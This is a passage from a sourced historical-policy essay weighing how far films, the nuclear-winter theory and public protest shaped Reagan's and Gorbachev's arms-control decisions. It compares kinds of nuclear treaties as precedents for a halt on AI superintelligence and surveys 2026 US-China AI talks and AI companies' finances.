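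Craig credits the film with more influence. He counts it among the events that sharply changed Reagan's words and actions that autumn. Yet he also writes that Reagan had always been a nuclear abolitionist and that his staff hid this. On that account, the film reversed Reagan's public position but changed his private views less. Craig adds that Reagan asked to see the film over his chief of staff's objections. A president who insists on watching a film about nuclear war is already worried about it, like the people who sought out *The War Game* at their local peace group.

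Reagan gave two speeches titled *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction* (1983), which allow a rough comparison of what he said before and after the film. On 16 July, he opened by quoting President Kennedy on peace as "the necessary, rational end of rational men". On 22 October, twelve days after the film, he called himself a husband, father and grandfather who knew what was at stake, and complained that good American efforts were getting nowhere. The October address may be a little more personal, but without the dates it would be hard to tell which one he gave after a film that had shaken him. Such addresses are also a poor guide to his mood because speechwriters draft them.

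Historians who see continuity have much more evidence than this. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, argues that Reagan strongly wanted to talk to Soviet leaders from his first days in office. He notes that Shultz sent Reagan a memorandum on improving relations in March 1983, seven months before the film, and that it resembled the policy senior officials settled on in November. On this reading, a thaw was under way by the summer of 1983, the destruction of the airliner interrupted it, and the January speech resumed it. That would explain the July address, which is hard to account for if the change came in the autumn.

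Able Archer is the weakest part of Fischer's explanation. The Soviet reaction to the exercise could not have frightened Reagan until he learned of it, and the National Security Archive finds that his administration at first dismissed the war scare and took it seriously only later. Reagan had also received a full briefing on the war plans twenty-one months before the one that November, though people sometimes write as if the November briefing was his first. It covered a new plan that the military chiefs had spent two years preparing at his request.

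Reagan also had ordinary reasons to give a softer speech in January 1984. He faced an election that November, the first Pershing missiles had reached West Germany, and he said in the speech that the United States was in its strongest position in years to deal with Moscow. He had said since 1982 that he would build up arms first and negotiate afterwards, and perhaps he thought the buildup was far enough along.

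### What changed that autumn

Reagan's attention to Soviet fear does look new in the diary, and it has little to do with what the film showed. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, he recorded a talk with Shultz about a small group of Soviet experts who would help open channels to Moscow. He wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack, without being soft on them. Leffler quotes him as writing that he had been surprised to learn, over three years, that many people at the top in Moscow were genuinely afraid of America. Leffler credits this growing empathy to the war-plan briefings, tutoring in Soviet history and conversations with foreign ambassadors, and does not use the film to explain it.

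Reagan could hardly have learned from *The Day After* that the Soviets were afraid, because it has no Soviet characters. In the assurance game, the film could only raise his estimate of the damage. In November he seems to have revised his estimate of the other player. He had thought of Soviet missiles as instruments of aggression, but he began to suspect that the people behind them expected an American attack. A side that believes its rival is frightened gains the option of reassuring it. Reagan's January speech, with its Ivan and Anya, reads much more like an attempt at reassurance than a repetition of the film's warning.

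In the same November diary entry, Reagan also wrote that he knew the film was "'anti-nuke' propaganda" but that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why the government must keep doing what it was doing. Gizmodo prints this beside the October entry and concludes that Reagan thought the film validated his policy. The November comment is a plan for handling the press, so it may not record what he felt. But it matches the conclusion he had reached privately in October, before anyone needed a line for the press. Within six weeks, he had been greatly depressed by the film, regarded it as his opponents' propaganda and found it a good argument for deterrence.

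The government acted accordingly. It deployed the Pershings on schedule, and Reagan did not withdraw them to bring the Soviet delegation back to Geneva.

### Soviet modellers with a line to the leadership

The story reached the Soviet side through scientific research. Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Computer Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had visited the United States in 1978 to learn how American climate models worked. In 1983 he applied a simplified American model to nuclear war. A run that took 40 hours on his computer would have taken about eight minutes on one of his American colleagues' machines. The report was ready by August, which was remarkably fast for Soviet science. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Academy, probably found the resources for the work.

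Velikhov also chaired the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defense of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat, which he and his colleagues formed after Reagan's missile-defence speech. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who worked with the committee, recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013) that Americans got to know one of its members, Sergei Kapitsa, in the autumn of 1983, when he commented on nuclear winter by satellite from Moscow. Kapitsa liked to cite Byron's poem "Darkness", written in the sunless summer after Tambora erupted. The Americans did not know that Velikhov already belonged to the circle of advisers around Gorbachev, who became leader in March 1985.

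So there was a short route from the climate model to the man who would run the country, but it is harder to establish what reached him that way. Most of the advice that von Hippel documents is about other things. Velikhov and his colleagues told Gorbachev that Reagan's missile shield would not work and that cheap countermeasures would defeat it, and Gorbachev called the shield "sheer fantasy" in an interview in September 1985. In 1986 they let American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site, which helped Gorbachev show that outsiders could verify a halt in nuclear testing. Von Hippel does not attribute any of these practical contributions to arms control to nuclear winter. He does say, in a Retro Report documentary, that Gorbachev had testified that the theory increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race.

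Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, and that knowing this had been "a great stimulus" to act. This is the best support for the Future of Life Institute's claim that he credited the discovery of nuclear winter. However, he was recalling events in retirement, in answer to a question that praised his courage, and he did not name Sagan. The stories that he personally told Reagan of his debt to Sagan are secondhand.

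### The theory as propaganda

The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment finished three months before Gorbachev took power, concluded that Soviet work on the subject mainly served "external political purposes". Its analysts described a large, well-coordinated campaign to get Western scientists to persuade their publics that the United States had too many weapons and needed no new ones. Soviet scientists publicly presented the theory as certain but admitted in private that it was not. They claimed that a war of 100 to 150 megatons, close to the lowest TTAPS case, could cause a nuclear winter. Because Aleksandrov had taken his data and model from the Americans, the analysts did not consider his results independent confirmation.

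The agencies were naturally inclined to suspect Moscow of propaganda, but they acknowledged the limits of what they knew. They had debriefed a Soviet scientist who had recently defected, and they knew that Velikhov claimed to have briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and a former chief of the general staff. They wrote that the leaders' private opinions were unknown. They did not expect the research alone to change Soviet weapons programmes. The leaders had been saying for twenty years that nuclear war would be a disaster, and cold and darkness would only make it worse.

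The analysts also considered what would follow if Soviet leaders did believe in nuclear winter. Because of the prevailing winds, smoke from Europe and America might reach the Soviet Union faster than Soviet smoke reached America, so the Soviet Union might suffer somewhat more. Fear of causing a nuclear winter would also conflict with the Soviet strategy of striking first and massively. The analysts suggested watching for larger Soviet civil defence food stocks, enough for about a year, as an early sign that the leaders took the theory seriously.

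Some people in Moscow may have believed the propaganda. Gorbachev's proposal of January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 raises a similar question about sincerity. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) recounts that senior officers and diplomats began drafting the plan in the spring of 1985. They thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a propaganda success. If the Americans accepted, the Soviet advantage in conventional weapons would count for more. Gorbachev, however, sincerely wanted what the plan proposed, and because his generals had written it, they could not easily oppose deep cuts later. Nuclear winter plays no part in the Archive's account of the plan's origins, but the episode shows how a text that officials wrote with propaganda in mind could become the policy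 of a leader who agreed with it.

Several of Reagan's advisers dismissed the plan as propaganda, but according to Paul Nitze, Reagan's first question was why they should wait until 2000. Reagan wrote in his diary that if it was a publicity stunt, the Soviets would be the ones to reveal it. Gorbachev knew nothing of this and went on believing that Washington had never taken the proposal seriously. By then both men wanted to be rid of nuclear weapons, but neither could be sure the other was sincere. They had to meet to find out, and more frightening stories would not have helped.

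### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Gorbachev wrote twenty years later that the accident "opened my eyes like nothing else". He explained that it had let him imagine much more clearly what a nuclear bomb would do, and that experts had told him one of his largest missiles contained a hundred Chernobyls.

The dates help in weighing this recollection against the competing one about nuclear winter. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985, joined Reagan that November in declaring that a nuclear war could not be won, and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons the following January. Chernobyl came after all three, so it cannot have caused them. The theory of nuclear winter came before them and could have caused them, but the timing doesn't show that it did, because forty years of more familiar knowledge about nuclear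 war and the cost of the arms race to a failing economy also came before them.

Chernobyl may have mattered more than the stories to what came next. Gorbachev saw radiation cross borders while his own officials concealed the facts. Within weeks he accepted foreign monitors at the nuclear test site, although scientists had started arranging this before the accident. Reagan noticed the political damage. According to Leffler, he told his staff after the accident that an agreement must not make Gorbachev look as if he had given up everything.

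Harris hopes a film can take the place of "a Chernobyl". Gorbachev had both a warning from scientists and an actual accident, and he later spoke more strongly about the accident. According to The Cipher Brief's *Apocalypse Now and Then*, *The Day After* reached Soviet viewers only in 1987, when the main Soviet decisions about medium-range missiles were already well advanced.

### What a story can do to a leader

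*WarGames* had the best-documented effect of any film on Reagan. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's reconstruction, Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether someone could really break into sensitive military computers. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The Future of Life Institute's claim about *WarGames* is therefore fairly well supported. But the directive had nothing to do with the film's message about futility. It came from a practical question that had an answer, which Reagan asked in a room with officials who could work on it.

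*The Day After* seems to have made Reagan feel more strongly something he already believed, but it did not raise a question of that kind for him. He recorded the feeling in his diary, which seldom expresses despair. The film also helped him explain in his memoir what a secret war plan was like, because he could compare the plan with a film that most of his readers had seen. Nuclear winter was useful to him in a similar way. He had been saying since 1982 that nobody would win a nuclear war, and now he could cite scientists. In February 1985, in remarks included in Retro Report's documentary, he brought up nuclear winter and said that "a great many reputable scientists" expected such a war to end in victory for no one.

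A story might also change when a leader acts. Fischer's argument supports no larger claim for the film than this, but a few months' difference in 1983 could have mattered a great deal. Reagan may have pushed harder for the January speech because he had seen Lawrence, Kansas, destroyed on screen. But the film did not set the direction of his policy. He already believed in deterrence, missile defence and eventual abolition, and he still believed in all three after watching it. Campaigners who want to show a president a film about superintelligence should expect a similar effect. A president who already wants a treaty might seek it sooner, and one who thinks that safety lies in building first might well build faster.

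Better evidence could help answer some of these questions. The drafts of the January 1984 speech would help most, especially if they show when work on it began and what Reagan added in his own hand. A plan for such a speech from before 10 October would be strong evidence against the film's influence, while a new passage about the horror of war in the weeks after that date would be some evidence for it. For Gorbachev, it would help to have minutes of Politburo meetings from 1985, before Chernobyl, in which he or Velikhov cited nuclear winter as a reason for a decision, or a Soviet military study that changed its targets because of the smoke. Records of the summits could settle whether Gorbachev ever mentioned Sagan to Reagan. Even a rise in Soviet grain reserves for civil defence would be better evidence than an interview given fifteen years later, because a government is unlikely to stockpile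 grain just to impress Western scientists.

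## From fear to treaties, and which treaties resemble a halt

Public fear could have pushed Reagan and Gorbachev towards a treaty even if no story changed either man's mind, because voters, legislators and nervous allies can put pressure on a government. But campaigners against AI development also need to know what kind of treaty such pressure tends to produce. Arms-control agreements differ in what they require, and the INF Treaty is one of the least like a halt.

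### Four kinds of agreement

Prevention stops a capability before it spreads. A halt ends further development but lets everyone keep what they have. A ceiling sets a maximum, which may be at or above current levels. A reduction requires governments to give up some of what they have.

| Kind | Cold War case | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international authority runs all dangerous nuclear work, and no country has bombs | Moscow and Washington could not agree |
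| Halt | Nuclear freeze, proposed in 1980 | Both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons | Washington refused |
| Ceiling | SALT, 1972 and 1979 | Limits on long-range missile launchers and, later, bombers | Both sides largely kept to the limits until 1986 |
| Reduction | INF Treaty, 1987 | Both sides destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Both sides finished by June 1991 |

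Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as a delegate, presented his plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium mines and reactors everywhere, inspect for secret work and punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The Americans would give up their bombs once this system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls later, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The plan failed after a vote that December in which the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

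The failure came despite frightening stories. John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which followed six survivors of the bombing, filled a whole issue of The New Yorker that August. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme a year earlier, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in 1949.

A weaker form of prevention later succeeded. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and the five that had already tested them promised only to negotiate about disarmament. Nearly every country joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. The treaty is a considerable success, but the superpowers designed it to restrain other countries and kept building nuclear weapons themselves.

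The 1972 SALT agreement held missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides put several warheads on a single missile, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. A cap on AI chips would have a similar weakness if developers found ways to get more out of each chip.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the superpowers signed on the same day in 1972, is a better precedent for halt advocates. It let each side keep a few fixed defences against missiles and forbade both to develop or test systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. The two governments therefore agreed to stop developing a technology that both could have pursued. They did so largely to preserve deterrence, since a country with working missile defences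 might have felt free to strike first.

### The test ban and *On the Beach*

The treaty that President John F. Kennedy's government signed with Britain and the Soviet Union in August 1963 is harder to classify. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it allowed them underground and did not halt the development of nuclear weapons.

Fear of fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, had been growing since March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was more than twice as powerful as expected. It contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that collects in bone. This gave even parents who had never expected a nuclear war a reason to object to the tests.

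Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* came out in 1957, and Stanley Kramer's film of it in December 1959. In the story, a nuclear war has killed everyone in the Northern Hemisphere, and people in Melbourne are waiting for the fallout to drift south. The government hands out suicide pills. Kramer opened the film in more than a dozen cities around the world on the same day and arranged a showing in Moscow. President Eisenhower's cabinet discussed how to respond to it, and his head of civil defence complained that it left people feeling hopeless. Critics correctly pointed out that fallout from the arsenals of the time would not have killed everyone in Australia.

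Given the dates, the film is unlikely to have caused the treaty. The three nuclear powers had already suspended testing in the autumn of 1958, a year before its premiere, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The treaty came nearly four years after the film and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev close to war. The novel came early enough to have strengthened the demand for a suspension, although protests over Bikini and scientists' warnings were already under way. It probably helped most by giving people a picture of an invisible danger. But the fallout in the story comes from a war, while the public campaign was about tests.

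Kennedy had wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Some underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so he asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev offered no more than three. They settled for banning the tests that each could detect from a distance. To win over his generals and the Senate, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing, and both superpowers exploded more nuclear devices after the treaty than before it. Both the strontium in children's milk and the protests declined.

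The test ban improved public health, but as a precedent for halting AI it mostly supports Soares's complaint about campaigns against deepfakes and job losses. If people object to a side effect, a government can deal with it and let development continue.

### The nuclear freeze

In her 1980 "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", Randall Forsberg proposed that the superpowers agree to a verifiable freeze on nuclear weapons and on the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Neither side would have to scrap anything or go first. Forsberg thought this would appeal to people who would never support unilateral disarmament. She also thought a complete freeze would be easier to check than a ceiling, because any new missile would be a violation.

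The idea of a nuclear freeze spread fast. In March 1982 more than 150 town meetings in Vermont endorsed it, and in June there was a huge rally in New York. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, and voters approved it in all but Arizona. About 60% of those who voted on it were in favour, though the margin in California was only about 52 to 48.

The House of Representatives rejected the nuclear freeze by two votes in August 1982. The Democrats gained 26 seats in November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The resolution only urged the president to negotiate, and an amendment would have ended any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month the House approved money to test the MX, a new long-range missile.

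The Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside the nuclear freeze proposal on 31 October 1983, one day after Sagan's article on nuclear winter appeared in *Parade* and three weeks before ABC broadcast *The Day After*. The freeze, the proposal closest to a halt, had grown into a mass movement before either story reached the public. Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, ran against Reagan the following year and lost 49 of 50 states.

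The Reagan administration had worked hard to defeat the movement. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told the historian Lawrence Wittner that he had run a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies for about a year, according to Wittner's essay in Boston Review. McFarlane told them all to make at least four public appearances within thirty days and, in every city they visited, to speak to a college, a civic group, a drive-time radio show and another talk show. In November 1982, Reagan claimed that Soviet agents had instigated the movement.

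Reagan also had a serious argument against a freeze. In 1982, it would have left the Soviet SS-20s in place and cancelled the American missiles meant to counter them. Most voters liked the freeze but suspected that Moscow would cheat, and the campaign could not show them otherwise. Support for a freeze also did not decide many people's votes. Only a president could negotiate a freeze, and Reagan did not want to.

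### What the INF Treaty required

Four years later Reagan signed a treaty that went beyond a freeze, but only for one kind of missile. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 (National Security Archive, 2019), a total of 2,692, by the deadline of 1 June 1991. Inspectors visited bases and watched the missiles being destroyed, and each country stationed a permanent team outside a missile plant in the other.

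The treaty did not require either government to destroy any warheads. Crews could remove the nuclear charge before they crushed or burned a missile, and the government could keep the charge. Both superpowers also had thousands of other warheads on submarines, bombers and long-range missiles that the treaty did not cover, so each could still have destroyed the other after the last banned missile was scrapped.

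### Why it happened

Wittner gives most of the credit to the peace movement. In November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", offering to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. That night Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British campaigner Mary Kaldor with a chuckle that "we got the idea from your banners". Some officials hoped the offer would fail. Thomas Graham of the arms-control agency said its purpose was to make sure the deployments went ahead, and Weinberger worried that Moscow might accept. Others denied any such plan, but everyone Wittner cites, including Reagan, connected the offer with antinuclear feeling in Europe. When Gorbachev accepted very similar terms in 1987, Washington could not easily back out of its own proposal, and Shultz thought that doing so would be "political dynamite".

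This is good evidence about where the zero option came from, since much of it is from officials who fought the movement and had no reason to exaggerate its influence. Wittner's account of 1987 is less certain. Until then, Gorbachev had insisted on one package covering medium-range missiles, long-range weapons and missile defence. In late February he told the Politburo that he would separate the medium-range missiles from the rest in response to "the state of public opinion around the world". Wittner says antinuclear activists had advised him to do so.

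A memorandum from the day before the decision, published by the National Security Archive, suggests other influences. In it, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev reported on a visit by Kissinger, Harold Brown and other prominent members of the American establishment. Some of the visitors had told the Soviet side that the package made progress impossible. Yakovlev argued that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, so Moscow needed a bold offer to get any agreement before he left office. He added that such an offer would distract Europeans from the nuclear tests that the Soviet Union was about to resume. The activists and the establishment visitors may well have given the same advice. But Yakovlev treated public opinion as something to win over, which is a weaker influence than a movement forcing a government to act.

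Wittner's essay describes protest that affected policy through marches, elections and votes on military spending. It does not mention *The Day After* or nuclear winter.

George H. W. Bush had a different explanation in 1992. He claimed that "we didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" and that "peace through strength" had worked. Stephan Kieninger, who has studied Shultz's diplomacy, argues more carefully that Soviet leaders refused to bargain seriously while they thought protests might keep the American missiles out of Europe. In 1982 they rejected an informal compromise of 75 launchers each, which hardliners in Washington also disliked, and in 1983 they rejected an offer of equal numbers of warheads. Once the Pershings arrived, Moscow had something to gain from a trade. The National Security Archive agrees that Soviet leaders found missiles with such short flight times especially threatening,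 and that the military supported the treaty for this reason.

The delay weakens that explanation. Soviet negotiators walked out in response to the first Pershings, and the main concessions came more than three years later, from a new leader. Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues have denied that American power intimidated them, though they would hardly want to admit it. American strength also had limits. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and Shultz concluded that the United States could not keep pace in building long-range missiles.

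Gorbachev's choices explain the timing best, because it is hard to imagine his predecessors making them. He agreed to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans and accepted stricter inspections than they had expected. He also included the Oka, a new missile that his side said could fly only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 of them, which angered many officers.

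Kieninger also stresses personal trust, which Shultz called "the coin of the realm". From 1983 Shultz met regularly with the Soviet ambassador, took him to a private two-hour meeting with Reagan, and worked on small matters such as consulates and grain sales before large ones. Those contacts probably kept the relationship from collapsing, but the Soviet records of 1987 show little warmth. In April Gorbachev told the Politburo that a conversation with Shultz had been "good but empty", and in October he complained to Shultz that the Americans were trying to squeeze as much as possible out of him. He signed the treaty six weeks later. He and Reagan did not need to trust each other very far, because the treaty put inspectors at the factory gates.

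These explanations mostly fit together. Protest helped bring about the American offer of zero, the deployments gave the Americans something to trade, and Gorbachev decided to make the trade. This is awkward for both camps that claim credit. There might have been no Pershings to exchange for the SS-20s if the freeze campaign had won in 1982, and Gorbachev might have had no American offer of zero to accept if Weinberger had got his way in 1981.

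### Limits that lapsed

The INF Treaty opened the way to much larger cuts. Beginning with START in 1991, Washington and Moscow retired most of their Cold War warheads, but in every agreement they kept enough to deter each other.

The agreements have since lapsed. In 2017 Russia began deploying a cruise missile that violated the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Donald Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the limits in the meantime. The US government wants an agreement that includes China, but as of December no negotiations had begun.

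Leaders can sincerely believe that a nuclear war is unwinnable and still let the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals expire. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The five original nuclear powers had made the same declaration in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Personal dislike of the weapons isn't enough either. In Averre's *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026), Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says that Trump "really hates nuclear weapons" and has done so since the 1980s.

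"Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them", Trump said in remarks reported by Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Advocates of an AI halt could quote him in support of acting before anyone has superintelligence, but the one attempt to act early on the bomb, when only one country had it, failed within a year.

### Shifting the bargain without winning

Supporters of the freeze can reply that a movement can matter without winning its demand, and Wittner's evidence supports them. Senators made their votes for even a reduced MX programme conditional on a serious arms-control policy, and the administration opened talks on long-range weapons in May 1982. Terry Dolan, a conservative organiser, complained that summer that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". He was exaggerating, since Reagan's officials kept fighting the freeze, but they did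 so by offering an alternative.

A campaign to ban AI development might likewise make safety tests or limits on the largest training runs look moderate, and politicians who reject the ban might adopt them. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that such measures would lower it would consider them well worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares would value them much less. Having two thousand fewer missiles left fewer ways for a war to start, but if, as they argue, any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, a policy that only changes who builds it, or how carefully, saves nobody unless it buys time for stronger measures.

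### Governments and the warnings about AI

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement proposes a mixture of prevention and a halt. Nobody has a superintelligence to give up, but the companies trying to build one would have to stop. Supporters include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. That is at least as wide a range of opinion as the freeze attracted. The single-sentence statement does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or inspect a suspected project. Disputes over control and inspection blocked both the Baruch Plan and the complete test ban.

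Some American legislators have taken up the demand. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI. On the Senate floor on 2 December, he declared AI a national emergency and also asked for a pause, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

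Sanders faces a president who disagrees with him, as the freeze campaign did. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his name for AI in general. But Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So far he has settled for a voluntary accord with domestic companies.

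Governments have responded mainly with dialogue. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Xi and Trump agreed to start talks on AI in May 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After a summit in Washington that September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China described the agreement as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

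The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He points out that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report such events. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent has since added that the two sides expect to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

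Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

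This most resembles a 1971 agreement in which the superpowers promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, and none of it is prevention, a halt, a ceiling or a reduction. Talks about accidents can come shortly before real limits. SALT followed the 1971 agreement by eight months, and a hotline between Washington and Moscow preceded the 1963 test ban by a few weeks. But the five original nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010, and Kimball says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

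The United Nations has not asked for a halt either. At a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a framework for managing AI risks and said the aim was not "to stop innovation or spread fear", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In September, world leaders spoke at the UN about restraining the AI race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions.

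Public pressure for a halt is also much weaker than in 1982. The week before the Shenzhen summit, about a hundred people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and the organisers announced rallies in about twenty other cities. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports that they wanted a binding treaty between the United States and China against superintelligence, similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They were asking for more than that treaty achieved, since the two countries leading the race would have to restrain themselves.

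Neither is close to doing so. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreement may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Reagan answered the freeze campaign similarly, insisting that the United States build up its strength before negotiating.

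## A danger that companies are building for profit

When Reagan agreed to scrap the Pershing II, he did not need the consent of its manufacturer, Martin Marietta. The US government had ordered the missiles and was the only customer. A government that wanted to halt AI development would have to stop companies that raise their own money and serve more than a billion people.

### One buyer and many investors

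When a government is the only buyer of a product, it can end production quickly. In June 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium cores for American warheads, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The plant stopped making cores that year and never restarted, and in January 1992 President George H. W. Bush cancelled the warhead that still needed them. Rockwell, which ran the plant at the time of the raid, could not sell the cores to anyone else.

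President Carter cancelled Rockwell's B-1 bomber in 1977, but Rockwell had subcontractors in 48 states, Congress kept paying for development, and Reagan ordered 100 of the bombers in 1981. Like AI companies, defence companies had shareholders, workers and lobbyists, and they sometimes got a cancelled weapon revived, but they could not build bombers without the government's money.

AI companies can raise money from private investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company expected to raise about $85 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares to business partners. The table lists the latest sales figures for Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, newest first.

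| Period | Company | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion a year | Press report, unaudited |
| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | $10 billion | Unnamed source, unaudited |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | about $17 billion | Company figure, interim |
| January to September 2026 | Anthropic | $33.2 billion | Company filing, interim |
| All of 2025 | Anthropic | $4.6 billion | Company filing, full year |

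Before a company lists its shares, auditors must check its full-year accounts but usually not its interim ones. The full-year figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). OpenAI has not listed, so its figures mostly reach the public through leaks, and they conflict. In late September Axios put its annual pace near $70 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives $10 billion for the whole third quarter, which is hard to reconcile with that pace. The newer and lower figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which adds that the annual pace had not risen in two months.

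Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes an operating profit. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), while Anthropic lost $567 million. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for nine months, but most of that was an accounting charge that arose because the company's rising valuation increased the recorded cost of its convertible notes.

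Anthropic's orders for computing equipment are a more serious constraint. Observer reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, some running to 2045. It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's sales at its third-quarter pace. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 by four larger technology companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up from $410 billion the year before.

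Anthropic's shareholders have less power over it than these sums suggest. Under the structure in its filing, its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Outside investors would struggle to force the founders to speed up, so the founders cannot easily blame them if the company doesn't slow down. But suppliers expect payment whoever controls the votes, and some of them, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, also have an interest in the company's growth because they took part in the private share sale.

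Rival companies that agree to hold back their products also risk prosecution as a cartel under competition law, a difficulty Reagan and Gorbachev did not face when negotiating over missiles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

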